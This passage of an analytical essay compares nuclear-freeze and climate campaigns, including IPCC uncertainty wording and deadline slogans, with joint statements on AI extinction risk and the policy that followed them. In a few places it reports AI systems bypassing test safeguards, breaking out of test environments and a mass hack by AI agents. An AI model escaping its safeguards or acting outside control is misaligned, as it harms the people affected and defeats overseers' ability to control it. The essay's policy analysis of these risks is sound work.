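But Meyer doesn't think the freeze failed. He argues that movements nearly always get less than they demand, and that activists should count smaller changes as victories. In his view the protests pushed Reagan to restore arms control, and this gave Gorbachev room for the reforms that eventually ended the Cold War.

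Wittner goes further in crediting the campaign. He writes that, with help from disarmament groups abroad, it had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, and Kemper quotes him giving the peace movement "the bulk of the credit" for the breakthrough that led to the INF Treaty. By the end of 1992 both sides had stopped testing and agreed to deep cuts. But they did most of this after Gorbachev took power or after the Soviet Union collapsed, so Wittner's case depends on showing that the protests made Gorbachev's task much easier.

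Kemper thinks it makes little sense to give either the movement or the diplomats all the credit. This seems right, since Reagan offered to eliminate medium-range missiles as early as 1981, though partly to take over the peace movement's demands. His change of tone in 1982 is better evidence of the movement's influence because it came while the campaign was growing fastest, but he may have been expressing an existing dislike of nuclear weapons.

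Warnings of extinction may also have had some effect. In a 1985 interview Reagan mentioned scientists who thought a nuclear war could wipe out the earth as we know it, and Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Politicians' accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, especially fifteen years later. Neither man needed to think extinction was certain to be influenced by the warnings.

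Meyer cautions against crediting the wording too much for the movement's size. He thinks movements against nuclear weapons grow mainly when experts are losing an argument inside government and turn to the public for help, as they did when SALT II stalled and Reagan began to rearm. Kemper notes that American opinion about nuclear weapons hardly changed between the Second World War and the late 1980s. Forsberg therefore seems to have found a demand that most people already agreed with, when they were unusually frightened, and not to have needed to persuade them that the danger was greater than they thought.

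After the campaign shrank, the remaining groups moved from bilateral ideas such as the freeze towards broader and more radical ones. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* (Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith, 1996) documents this shift using surveys of American peace organisations from 1988 and 1992. The end of the Cold War explains some of it, because a deal between two superpowers made less sense once one of them had disappeared. Marullo and his colleagues think the new frames also helped organisations survive while few people were joining. A radical message may keep committed members together at such times, even if a minimal one attracts more people.

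## Climate change: consensus reports, deadlines and rival coalitions

Climate campaigners can cite an official body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that reports what scientists agree on and how sure they are. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988. Its authors review published research in reports that governments then endorse. Activists have often wanted to make stronger claims, and some of their deadlines have now passed, so we can check what happened.

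### How the panel reports doubt

IPCC authors describe probabilities with a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the main terms like this:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
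| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so authors who put an event at 70% and 95% can both call it "likely". Signatories of an AI statement can similarly share the words "a real risk". Unlike "a real risk", though, "likely" has a printed definition, and an author who puts the event at 40% could not honestly use it.

The scale works poorly for rare disasters. A one in five chance that AI kills everyone would count as "unlikely", and opponents would surely quote the word without the number. Mastrandrea and colleagues mention evidence that readers interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome is. They prefer a numerical range when authors have enough information to give one.

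Authors also use a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Confidence is not a probability, since someone can be very sure that a risk is only 20%. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors are supposed to say so and give no confidence level. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says readers get lost among these scales, which is understandable, since "medium" can describe the evidence, the agreement or the confidence.

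The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* uses the likelihood and confidence scales together in its passage on sea level. If emissions are very high, the sea will likely be 0.63 to 1.01 metres above its recent level by 2100 (medium confidence), but a rise approaching 2 metres cannot be ruled out (low confidence), because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. A scientist who expects 80 centimetres and a colleague who worries about 2 metres can both accept this passage, because it includes both views instead of averaging them or dropping the more alarming one.

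Governments accept the IPCC's long main reports as a whole but go through the short summaries line by line. The scientists take part in these sessions to make sure that any change fits the underlying report (IPCC, 2024). De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes what happens when delegates object to a sentence. The chair can send a few delegations into a corridor for a "huddle", or a larger number to a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If they still can't agree, the dissenters can record their view in a footnote or in the minutes, or everyone can agree to delete the sentence. Governments usually choose the minutes because they dislike seeing their names in the summary.

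A sentence passes when nobody in the room asks to speak against it. Approval makes the sentence harder for governments to disown, but they can still try. For example, after approving the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a note added to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

Governments can also use these sessions to weaken a summary's message. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia did this to the 2023 summary. Scientists have some power to resist, since the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. De Pryck writes that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, but suddenly became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

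### The charge of "least drama"

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to understate danger, especially when they write assessments together, and called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

Their best evidence concerns sea level and ice. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average sea level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than models had simulated. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but it assumed that the ice sheets would flow at a roughly constant rate, because its models could not simulate changes in the flow. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as 2 metres.

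Brysse and colleagues blame scientists' own values more than outside pressure. Scientists prize restraint and dispassion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for an unremarkable one. Criticism also makes them more cautious. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. When a mild late winter prevented it, newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that many of the IPCC scientists' best guesses were more pessimistic than the ones they published.

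Defenders of the IPCC have several answers. Its projections of warming have held up well, and Brysse and colleagues concede that the first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea level rise. Their paper covered a fairly small number of projections, and several of the studies it relied on used much the same data. Several of the 2007 report's authors said that leaving out faster ice flow was the best judgement available at the time, and the report included a caveat about it. Responding to a newspaper article that made a broader charge of understatement, the climate scientist Alexis Berg told the fact-checking site Science Feedback that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

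The charge therefore seems right about ice and sea level in those years, but weak as a general rule. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, noted that the IPCC's 2021 report raised the sea level projections again and introduced the possibility of a rise of nearly 2 metres. This suggests that a consensus document can include an alarming possibility without calling it probable, as long as the authors label it honestly.

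### Where "12 years" came from

In October 2018, the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* concluded that warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Those dates were 12 to 34 years away. Separately, the report found that in scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030.

The Guardian (2018) reported scientists' warning that the world had "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C, and that even half a degree more would significantly worsen droughts, floods and poverty. Activists soon shortened this to "12 years". They took the early end of a range of dates, dropped the word "likely", and treated a temperature the world might pass as a deadline after which it would be too late.

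Allen (2019), in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, explains how the range arises. Myles Allen was the lead author responsible for this part of the report. His best estimate was that the world had warmed by just over 1°C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2°C a decade. With the rounded figures, the time left before 1.5°C was

(1.5 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 2.5 decades

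or a little less with the exact ones, which is why he expected to reach 1.5°C around 2040. But the world might already have warmed by 1.2°C, and the rate might be 0.25°C a decade:

(1.5 − 1.2) / 0.25 = 1.2 decades

This gives 2030. Both sets of figures were within the range of uncertainty, and the slogan used the second.

Allen thought the slogan was misleading whether people took it to mean that chaos would arrive in 12 years or that they had 12 years to prevent it. Another quarter of a degree of warming by 2030 would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers on strike, and he wondered what they would think then. Emissions also had to start falling immediately, so people did not have 12 years to act. He supported the strikes and wanted the strikers to be angry about injustice, including the bill their parents' generation was leaving them.

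Some scientists were less critical of the 2030 target. Daniel Swain, quoted in UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*, found it useful because it showed how much the next decade mattered, though he said no scientist claims that a "magical threshold" decides whether the climate stays habitable.

Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group launched in 2018, demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions even earlier, by 2025. Net zero means emitting no more greenhouse gas than is removed. In *2025 is the year Extinction Rebellion demanded we should go zero carbon* (Read, 2025), Rupert Read, who helped launch the group, says the date showed that its members were serious about the emergency. He also says Britain would have to reach net zero by then if it used only its fair share of the world's remaining emissions. This second reason depends on a view of fairness, so the date was not purely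 a scientific finding.

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, made the most extreme claim when he told the BBC in 2019 that science predicted climate change would kill six billion people this century. Science Feedback found no published study that predicted this and no credible account of how it could happen. Extinction Rebellion's members had to answer for the claim, though most had never made it. In its *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020), the group accepted that people had "understandably" questioned the figure and complained that Zion Lights, a former spokeswoman, kept using it against the group.

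### When the dates passed

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) predicted in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that politicians would find ways to extend deadlines, for instance by letting temperatures exceed the limit and promising to bring them down later, or by cooling the planet artificially. They also warned that governments might use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian rule. They expected people who were not already worried to find the message alarmist, and cynics to accuse climate scientists of crying wolf when the expected disaster failed to arrive on time.

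The protests got results at first. e-mc2.gr's *Extinction Rebellion may have gone quiet* (2025), an opinion piece, credits the group's blockades in April 2019 with helping to persuade Parliament to declare a climate emergency days later. It cites a poll taken after the blockades in which 24% of people ranked climate among their top issues, well up from three months earlier. That June, Parliament made it a legal duty to reach net zero by 2050, though the protesters had demanded 2025.

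In 2017, seven prominent figures wrote in Nature that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not start falling by 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) pointed out that the three years were up and asked what people were supposed to do now.

Extinction Rebellion had demanded that Britain reach net zero by 2025, but when January 2025 came the country was nowhere near it. In *It’s 2025… now what?* (2025), the group insisted that it had been right to demand 2025 and argued that every tenth of a degree still mattered. It also gave local groups a messaging pack, *It's 2025 now what?* (2025), for talking about the date. The new argument was better than the old one, since harm does rise gradually with temperature. But anyone who had believed that 2025 was a point of no return now had some reason to give up, and the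 deadline had been unnecessary for people who already believed that harm was gradual.

The prediction about extending deadlines has largely come true. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late 19th century, although the Paris goal refers to an average over decades. In October 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said overshooting 1.5°C was inevitable, and officials now talk about returning to that level later in the century.

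The evidence for the cry-wolf prediction is much weaker. The British public's sense of urgency had faded by 2025, but a pandemic and a steep rise in living costs came in between, so we can't say how much the missed dates contributed. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who remembered "12 years" lost more trust in scientists than people who had never heard it.

Campaigners can also argue for urgency without giving a date. An essay in Asterisk says uncertainty is reason enough to cut emissions, because we don't need to know exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be before we insure against it. People with very different forecasts can accept this argument, which is close to Schell's weaker point about nuclear war.

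### The alliance behind cap-and-trade

American environmental groups tried a much quieter strategy ten years before the school strikes. In 2007 several of them, including the Environmental Defense Fund, joined large companies such as General Electric, Duke Energy and BP America in the US Climate Action Partnership. They wanted a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The partners hoped that if big polluters and environmentalists agreed on a bill first, moderate politicians of both parties would support it.

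In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill that borrowed heavily from the partnership's plan. Only eight Republicans voted for it. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, and in July Senate Democratic leaders gave up on climate legislation without holding a vote.

In a 2013 report on the failure, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the partners had bargained with companies as if Republicans were still open to a deal, when conservative voters and media had been turning against climate action since about 2007. A company's endorsement did not help a senator who feared losing a primary. She also thought the environmental groups had spent too much on advertising and too little on organising people outside Washington. The campaign for President Obama's health reform, by contrast, had unions and local groups pressing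 for it in most states, some of them demanding more than the bill offered. For the next attempt, she favoured a plan that would return the money from permits to citizens, so that ordinary people would have a benefit to defend.

The blogger Joseph Romm replied that she let Obama off too lightly, since he had put health care first and never fought hard for the climate bill. Under Senate rules, the bill needed 60 votes, but the Democrats had only 59 seats after January 2010, and several of their senators came from coal or manufacturing states. Unemployment was also close to 10%. The bill might therefore have failed even with a large movement behind it.

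Skocpol compares only two bills, so she can't show which of these causes mattered most. But she seems right that the companies could not deliver the Republican votes that were the main reason for bargaining with them. Canada later tried her remedy, with discouraging results. From 2019 its government returned most of the money from its carbon charge on fuel to households, but the charge stayed unpopular, and the government dropped it for consumers in 2025.

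Company leaders' signatures can make an AI statement harder to dismiss, as those of three chief executives did for the 2023 extinction statement. But such signatures do not commit legislators to anything, and a company can leave the coalition once a law would cost it money.

### McKibben and divestment

The writer Bill McKibben, who had helped found the campaign group 350.org, drew a different lesson from the failure of cap-and-trade. In a 2012 article in Rolling Stone he compared two numbers. People could burn fuel that would release about 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a reasonable chance of staying below 2°C. Companies and oil-producing countries already held reserves containing 2,795 billion tonnes. The share they would have to leave in the ground was therefore

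1 − 565 / 2,795 ≈ 80%

McKibben called the fossil fuel industry a public enemy and urged universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in it.

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied how McKibben's divestment campaign affected public debate, using software to analyse about 42,000 American news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. Divestment itself gained only limited ground. But as the campaign entered the debate, previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention and came to look more respectable. Business writers also began to discuss "stranded assets", reserves that would lose their value if governments enforced a climate target. Schifeling and Hoffman interpret this as a radical flank effect that works through ideas instead of through organisations.

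This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, in which a radical agenda had no significant effect on support for a moderate group. Simpson and colleagues asked individuals about a group they had just read about, while Schifeling and Hoffman measured what newspapers discussed over several years. A radical demand could easily make a milder policy more newsworthy without making its advocates more popular. The newspaper study also has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that interest in carbon taxes grew because cap-and-trade had just failed. Despite the attention, Congress has never passed a carbon tax.

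McKibben's position was radical because of whom he blamed and what he demanded. His carbon budget figures came from published research, and a cautious scientist could check his arithmetic. His success is therefore some evidence for making bold demands, but not for claiming more certainty than most experts have.

### Laws and reversals up to 2026

Congress finally passed a large climate law in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act. It offered about $370 billion in clean energy subsidies and did not cap emissions or tax carbon. Vice-President Harris broke a tie in the Senate to pass it. In July 2025, Vice-President Vance broke another tie to pass a law that ended many of those subsidies early. Much of the new investment had gone to Republican districts, but only two House Republicans voted against the final bill.

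The second Trump administration also attacked the institutions the movement had relied on. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month the administration announced it would withdraw from the 1992 UN climate treaty and from the IPCC. In February the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal climate rules. In Britain, the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act, which nearly every MP had supported in 2008.

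The world has made some progress. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement ten years earlier. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the drop, and government support helped make them cheap. But fossil fuel emissions reached a record in 2025, so they would have to fall extremely fast to meet the 2030 figure behind the slogan.

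None of the strategies produced a US federal law that was safe from reversal after the next election. Governments had approved the scientists' careful wording line by line, but one of them still withdrew.

### What a joint statement on AI could copy

Drafters of an AI statement could use several of the IPCC's methods now. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. Organisers could collect signatories' risk estimates privately in the same way and publish the spread. In the earlier example of ten people whose estimates ran from 1% to 99%, all ten could sign a sentence saying that the middle six estimates fell between 5% and 60%. A minister would learn far more from that sentence than from "a real risk", and nobody would have to endorse anyone else's number.

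Drafters could also copy the rule that authors should judge a cause and its effect separately. For AI, that means judging the chance that anyone builds superintelligence separately from the danger if they do. A statement could say explicitly that the evidence is limited and agreement is low, but that extinction cannot be ruled out. People who dissent on one point could sign with a footnote, as governments may. If the organisers of the privately circulated ban statement had offered this, they might have kept some of the researchers who wanted a caveat the statement lacked.

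The defined likelihood terms would be much harder for AI coalitions to borrow. Under the IPCC's rules, authors should normally have high confidence in a finding before they attach a probability to it, and should not give a confidence level when they know little about the processes involved. An AI panel that followed these rules would probably publish no probability of extinction, whether 5% or 99%. Signatories can still report personal estimates, but they should present them as opinions, not scientific findings.

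Line-by-line approval also depends on shared measurements. When a delegate objects to a sentence about sea level, the scientists can cite a chapter based on decades of readings from tide gauges and satellites. Brysse and colleagues could accuse the IPCC of excessive caution only because they had measurements of sea level. AI researchers can measure how long a task a model can finish or how often it breaks out of a test environment, but they have no agreed way to turn these results into a probability of extinction. If governments negotiated a summary of AI risk line by line today, the scientists drafting it would have much less evidence to cite when a delegate wanted a sentence removed.

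Setting a deadline requires a way to estimate it. Climate scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches a given limit, because peak warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. Campaigners still turned a range of 12 to 34 years into a 12-year deadline. Nobody has found a comparable relationship between the computing power that companies use and the danger of losing control of AI, so a coalition that announced a last safe year or model size would be guessing. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement avoids this problem because it sets no date.

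## What followed the AI statements in policy

Several politicians have quoted the AI statements, which shows at least that the statements reached them. It is much harder to show that a statement changed what a government did, because these politicians were also watching AI improve, meeting company lobbyists and reading about accidents.

### The pause letter and the AI Act

No AI company paused. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the March 2023 letter, and that Elon Musk, a signatory, launched an AI company that July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was criticising the letter at the time rather than complying with it.

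The letter may have had more effect in Brussels. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied with an open letter. They disagreed with some of the original letter's more alarming claims but accepted its main message, promised rules for the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and asked for a world summit on AI. The Act, which passed in 2024, contains such rules.

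The letter probably had only a small influence on the Act, though. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, governments were discussing general-purpose AI before the letter appeared, and ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft obvious. Transformer credits safety advocates who worked inside regulatory bodies with some of the Act's testing and transparency requirements. Still, these legislators said that they discounted the letter's alarm but gave the subject their attention.

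### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Officials found the extinction statement easier to use, perhaps because it was short enough to quote in a speech. Two weeks after it appeared, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that experts had declared AI a threat to humanity "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had written only "alongside", which does not mean the risks are equal. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it that October, a few days before hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet and that some experts thought it would never happen.

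At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of control, but they did not mention extinction. Leaders who quoted that word in their own speeches accepted weaker wording in a text they all had to agree on.

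Sunak announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, which seems to have given him a good quotation to support a step he was already inclined to take. In April he had set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. Six days before the statement came out, he had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account of that meeting mentioned existential threats.

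The statement can't have caused Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee, which took place two weeks earlier. Dario Amodei, who signed the statement in May, testified in July. He called long-term risks abstract and distant, and directed senators' attention to nearer dangers such as biological weapons.

President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023 and imposed reporting requirements on the developers of the largest models. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told reporters that Biden had been alarmed by fake images of himself and by voice cloning, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had added to his worries. Reed's account, one of the few from staff about what influenced a leader, does not mention any joint statement. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

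### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI continues to use the extinction statement with British legislators. The group asks them to sign its *Campaign Statement*, which has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories state that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. In the second, they say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

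Like *The MisAnthropic Statement*, this statement attributes the prediction of extinction to others, so legislators can sign it without making that prediction themselves. The second paragraph, which is about security, is the boldest of the three. The third is easy for Labour members to support because the promise was in their own manifesto.

By May 2026, 125 legislators had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved parliaments, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of those who did not already support the campaign, about 48% signed after a meeting. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open than those who don't. Even so, this is a high rate for a group that began with no parliamentary contacts.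 In The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said that most lawmakers still hadn't heard about superintelligence. Some may therefore have first learned of it from ControlAI's briefing.

Public pressure was much less effective. ControlAI's British supporters sent over 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures.

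The campaign gives some support to both sides of the argument over plain speaking. ControlAI's staff tell lawmakers what is at stake "without mincing words", according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), and about half then sign. That is roughly what Nate Soares would expect, but the statement they sign is mild, and nobody has tried the same briefing without mentioning extinction. In Canada, the group uses a stronger text that asks the government to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. Its list of Canadian supporters includes a member who signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs, so a bolder demand does not always deter politicians.

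The signatures have led to two debates in the House of Lords and some draft legislation. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Later in the year one of the MPs, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the Brexit campaign. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

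Ministers decide what the government will support, and lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies over about the same period, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but it suggests that 125 signatures are still far from producing a government bill.

### Two bills in Congress

The clearest case of joint statements entering draft legislation is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders prepared in March 2026 to halt the construction of AI data centres. He quoted both the pause letter and the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement in the bill's findings.

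Neither group of signatories had asked for what Sanders proposed. Under his bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws on product safety, job losses, electricity prices, the environment and union labour. He also cited ten prominent people on the dangers of AI. Six of the citations are about machines replacing workers, and only one gives a probability of extinction, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

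A quotation in a bill is weak evidence that the quoted text caused it. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Sanders would have written such a bill without the statements, and a 90% chance with them. If the statements could only make the bill more likely, the chance that they made the difference, given that he did write it, is

(0.90 − 0.80) / 0.90 ≈ 11%

These numbers are invented, but Sanders had many other reasons to oppose data centres, and Steve Bannon shared enough of them to take the same side.

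In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its demand is much closer to that of the superintelligence statement, but their announcement does not mention any joint statement, including *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which also proposed criminal penalties for executives. Sanders and Casar instead cited the July hack, which involved more than a thousand AI agents and took OpenAI nearly two weeks to discover, and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous.

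Many signatories of the superintelligence statement could reasonably reject this bill. They asked for a prohibition that scientists and the public could eventually lift, while this one is permanent. The bill's definition is also much wider. In their summary of the Act, Sanders and Casar include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet that definition.

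People with different risk estimates still endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path.

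Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and both of its sponsors are progressives. The superintelligence statement's broad list of supporters included prominent conservatives such as Bannon, but neither he nor the seven former members of Congress whose names the Future of Life Institute advertised can vote on the bill.

### World leaders at the UN

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries as signatories. Von der Leyen signed, but nobody signed on behalf of the United States, China, Britain or France.

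The leaders first cited recent incidents in which AI systems had bypassed test safeguards and entered real computer systems. They then cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. They did not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence" or ask for a pause.

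The Future of Life Institute announced the week's events with a headline about world leaders calling "to rein in superintelligence race", which describes the institute's own aim better than the text the leaders signed. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the calls but thought they lacked practical solutions. He wanted licensing, criminal liability and a halt to self-improving AI systems.

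Guterres asked that week for "responsible pacing" of AI. He may have taken the word "pacing" from *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees had published on 29 July. A group that met in Rome had already issued its own warning in a declaration on 16 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. News of the hack came out the same day. If the hack encouraged both the employees and the leaders to speak out, the leaders might have done so without the employees' statement, even if they borrowed its wording.

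The call had some follow-up. In November governments and companies pledged in Paris to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, and a Finnish minister said it had heeded the leaders' call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The summit's main message, as her ministry described it, was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, a position broad enough for almost anyone to sign.

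### Export controls and a lawsuit

An administration that opposes most AI regulation took what was probably the most forceful government action against an advanced model in these years. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was much more capable than its earlier public models. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July.

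A June executive order had also set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this arrangement licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

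A joint statement seems unlikely to have prompted this. The government acted within days of a new model's release and used a law meant for national security. In September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The administration has refused to publish information about the framework, so its reasons are partly a guess, but the model's abilities explain the timing much better than any statement campaigners had signed.

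Plaintiffs have begun using individual warnings in court. On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI developers under California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July hack and then turns to what company leaders have said. It quotes Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's 25% figure. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

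Anthropic can hardly dismiss Amodei's estimate as the view of an ignorant outsider, as it might a campaigner's forecast. But warning of a danger is not in itself unlawful. If the suit succeeds, lawyers at other companies will probably advise executives to stop giving such estimates.

### What lawmakers say moved them

The politicians who acted in the autumn of 2026 talked mostly about incidents. Sanders said that nearly every day brought "a frightening new story" about companies losing control of their technology, and the signatories of the leaders' call cited the incidents before the experts. Politicians choose their public reasons to suit an audience, so these statements are imperfect evidence of what persuaded them. They are consistent with the Engagious focus groups, where the story of the hack convinced conservatives who had not been convinced by company heads' warnings.

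Earlier warnings may have helped people understand the hack. A senator who had never heard of AI escaping human control might have taken it for an ordinary security failure. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has systematically interviewed legislators or their staff to check it, and campaigners have an interest in promoting it.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came too late to explain the March bill or ControlAI's first 125 signatures. It may have contributed to the leaders' call, which appeared while newspapers were still discussing him. Governors with presidential ambitions were also publishing AI plans that month, and an election was close.

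The November election may do more for AI legislation than any of the statements. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI laws are now much more likely. But AI does not seem to have decided most people's votes. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though voters can call many things a major factor. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue. If the new Congress passes an AI law, campaigners will be tempted to take credit for an opportunity that came largely from voters' anger about other things.

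AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million on the election, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Gage warns that the groups' results are hard to separate from the Democratic wave. All of one group's targets lost, but most of them were Republicans, and most of the Republicans backed by safety groups also lost.

### Opposition to the warnings

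Some officials have used the warnings as a reason to resist regulation. Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to get rules that suited it. Anthropic's leaders avoid near-certainty and make much weaker claims than MIRI does, but this did not protect them from the accusation.

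Organised opposition seems to have had more to do with regulation itself than with public statements about AI risk. In August 2025, investors and executives announced a political network with more than $100 million to fight AI regulation. This was two months before the superintelligence statement and shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, so neither can have provoked it. The 2023 statements could have contributed, but companies with that much money at stake would probably have fought costly regulation anyway.

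California gives some idea of what kind of law can pass despite such opposition. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires developers to be open about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and creates a way to report critical safety incidents. Soares would find it far too weak, but it is binding, unlike any of the bills or declarations that quote a joint statement.

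### Credit for breadth and for alarm

Broad coalitions have been more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. Before 99 senators voted in 2025 to strike out the moratorium on state AI laws, they had heard from a wide range of opponents. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that the same kind of coalition cannot easily make a deal. Some AI safety advocates might let a federal law override state laws in return for narrow safety rules, but he thinks child safety groups, unions and populists never would. He suspects their opposition discouraged some potential sponsors of one such proposal, the Trahan-Obernolte bill, though he can't say how many.

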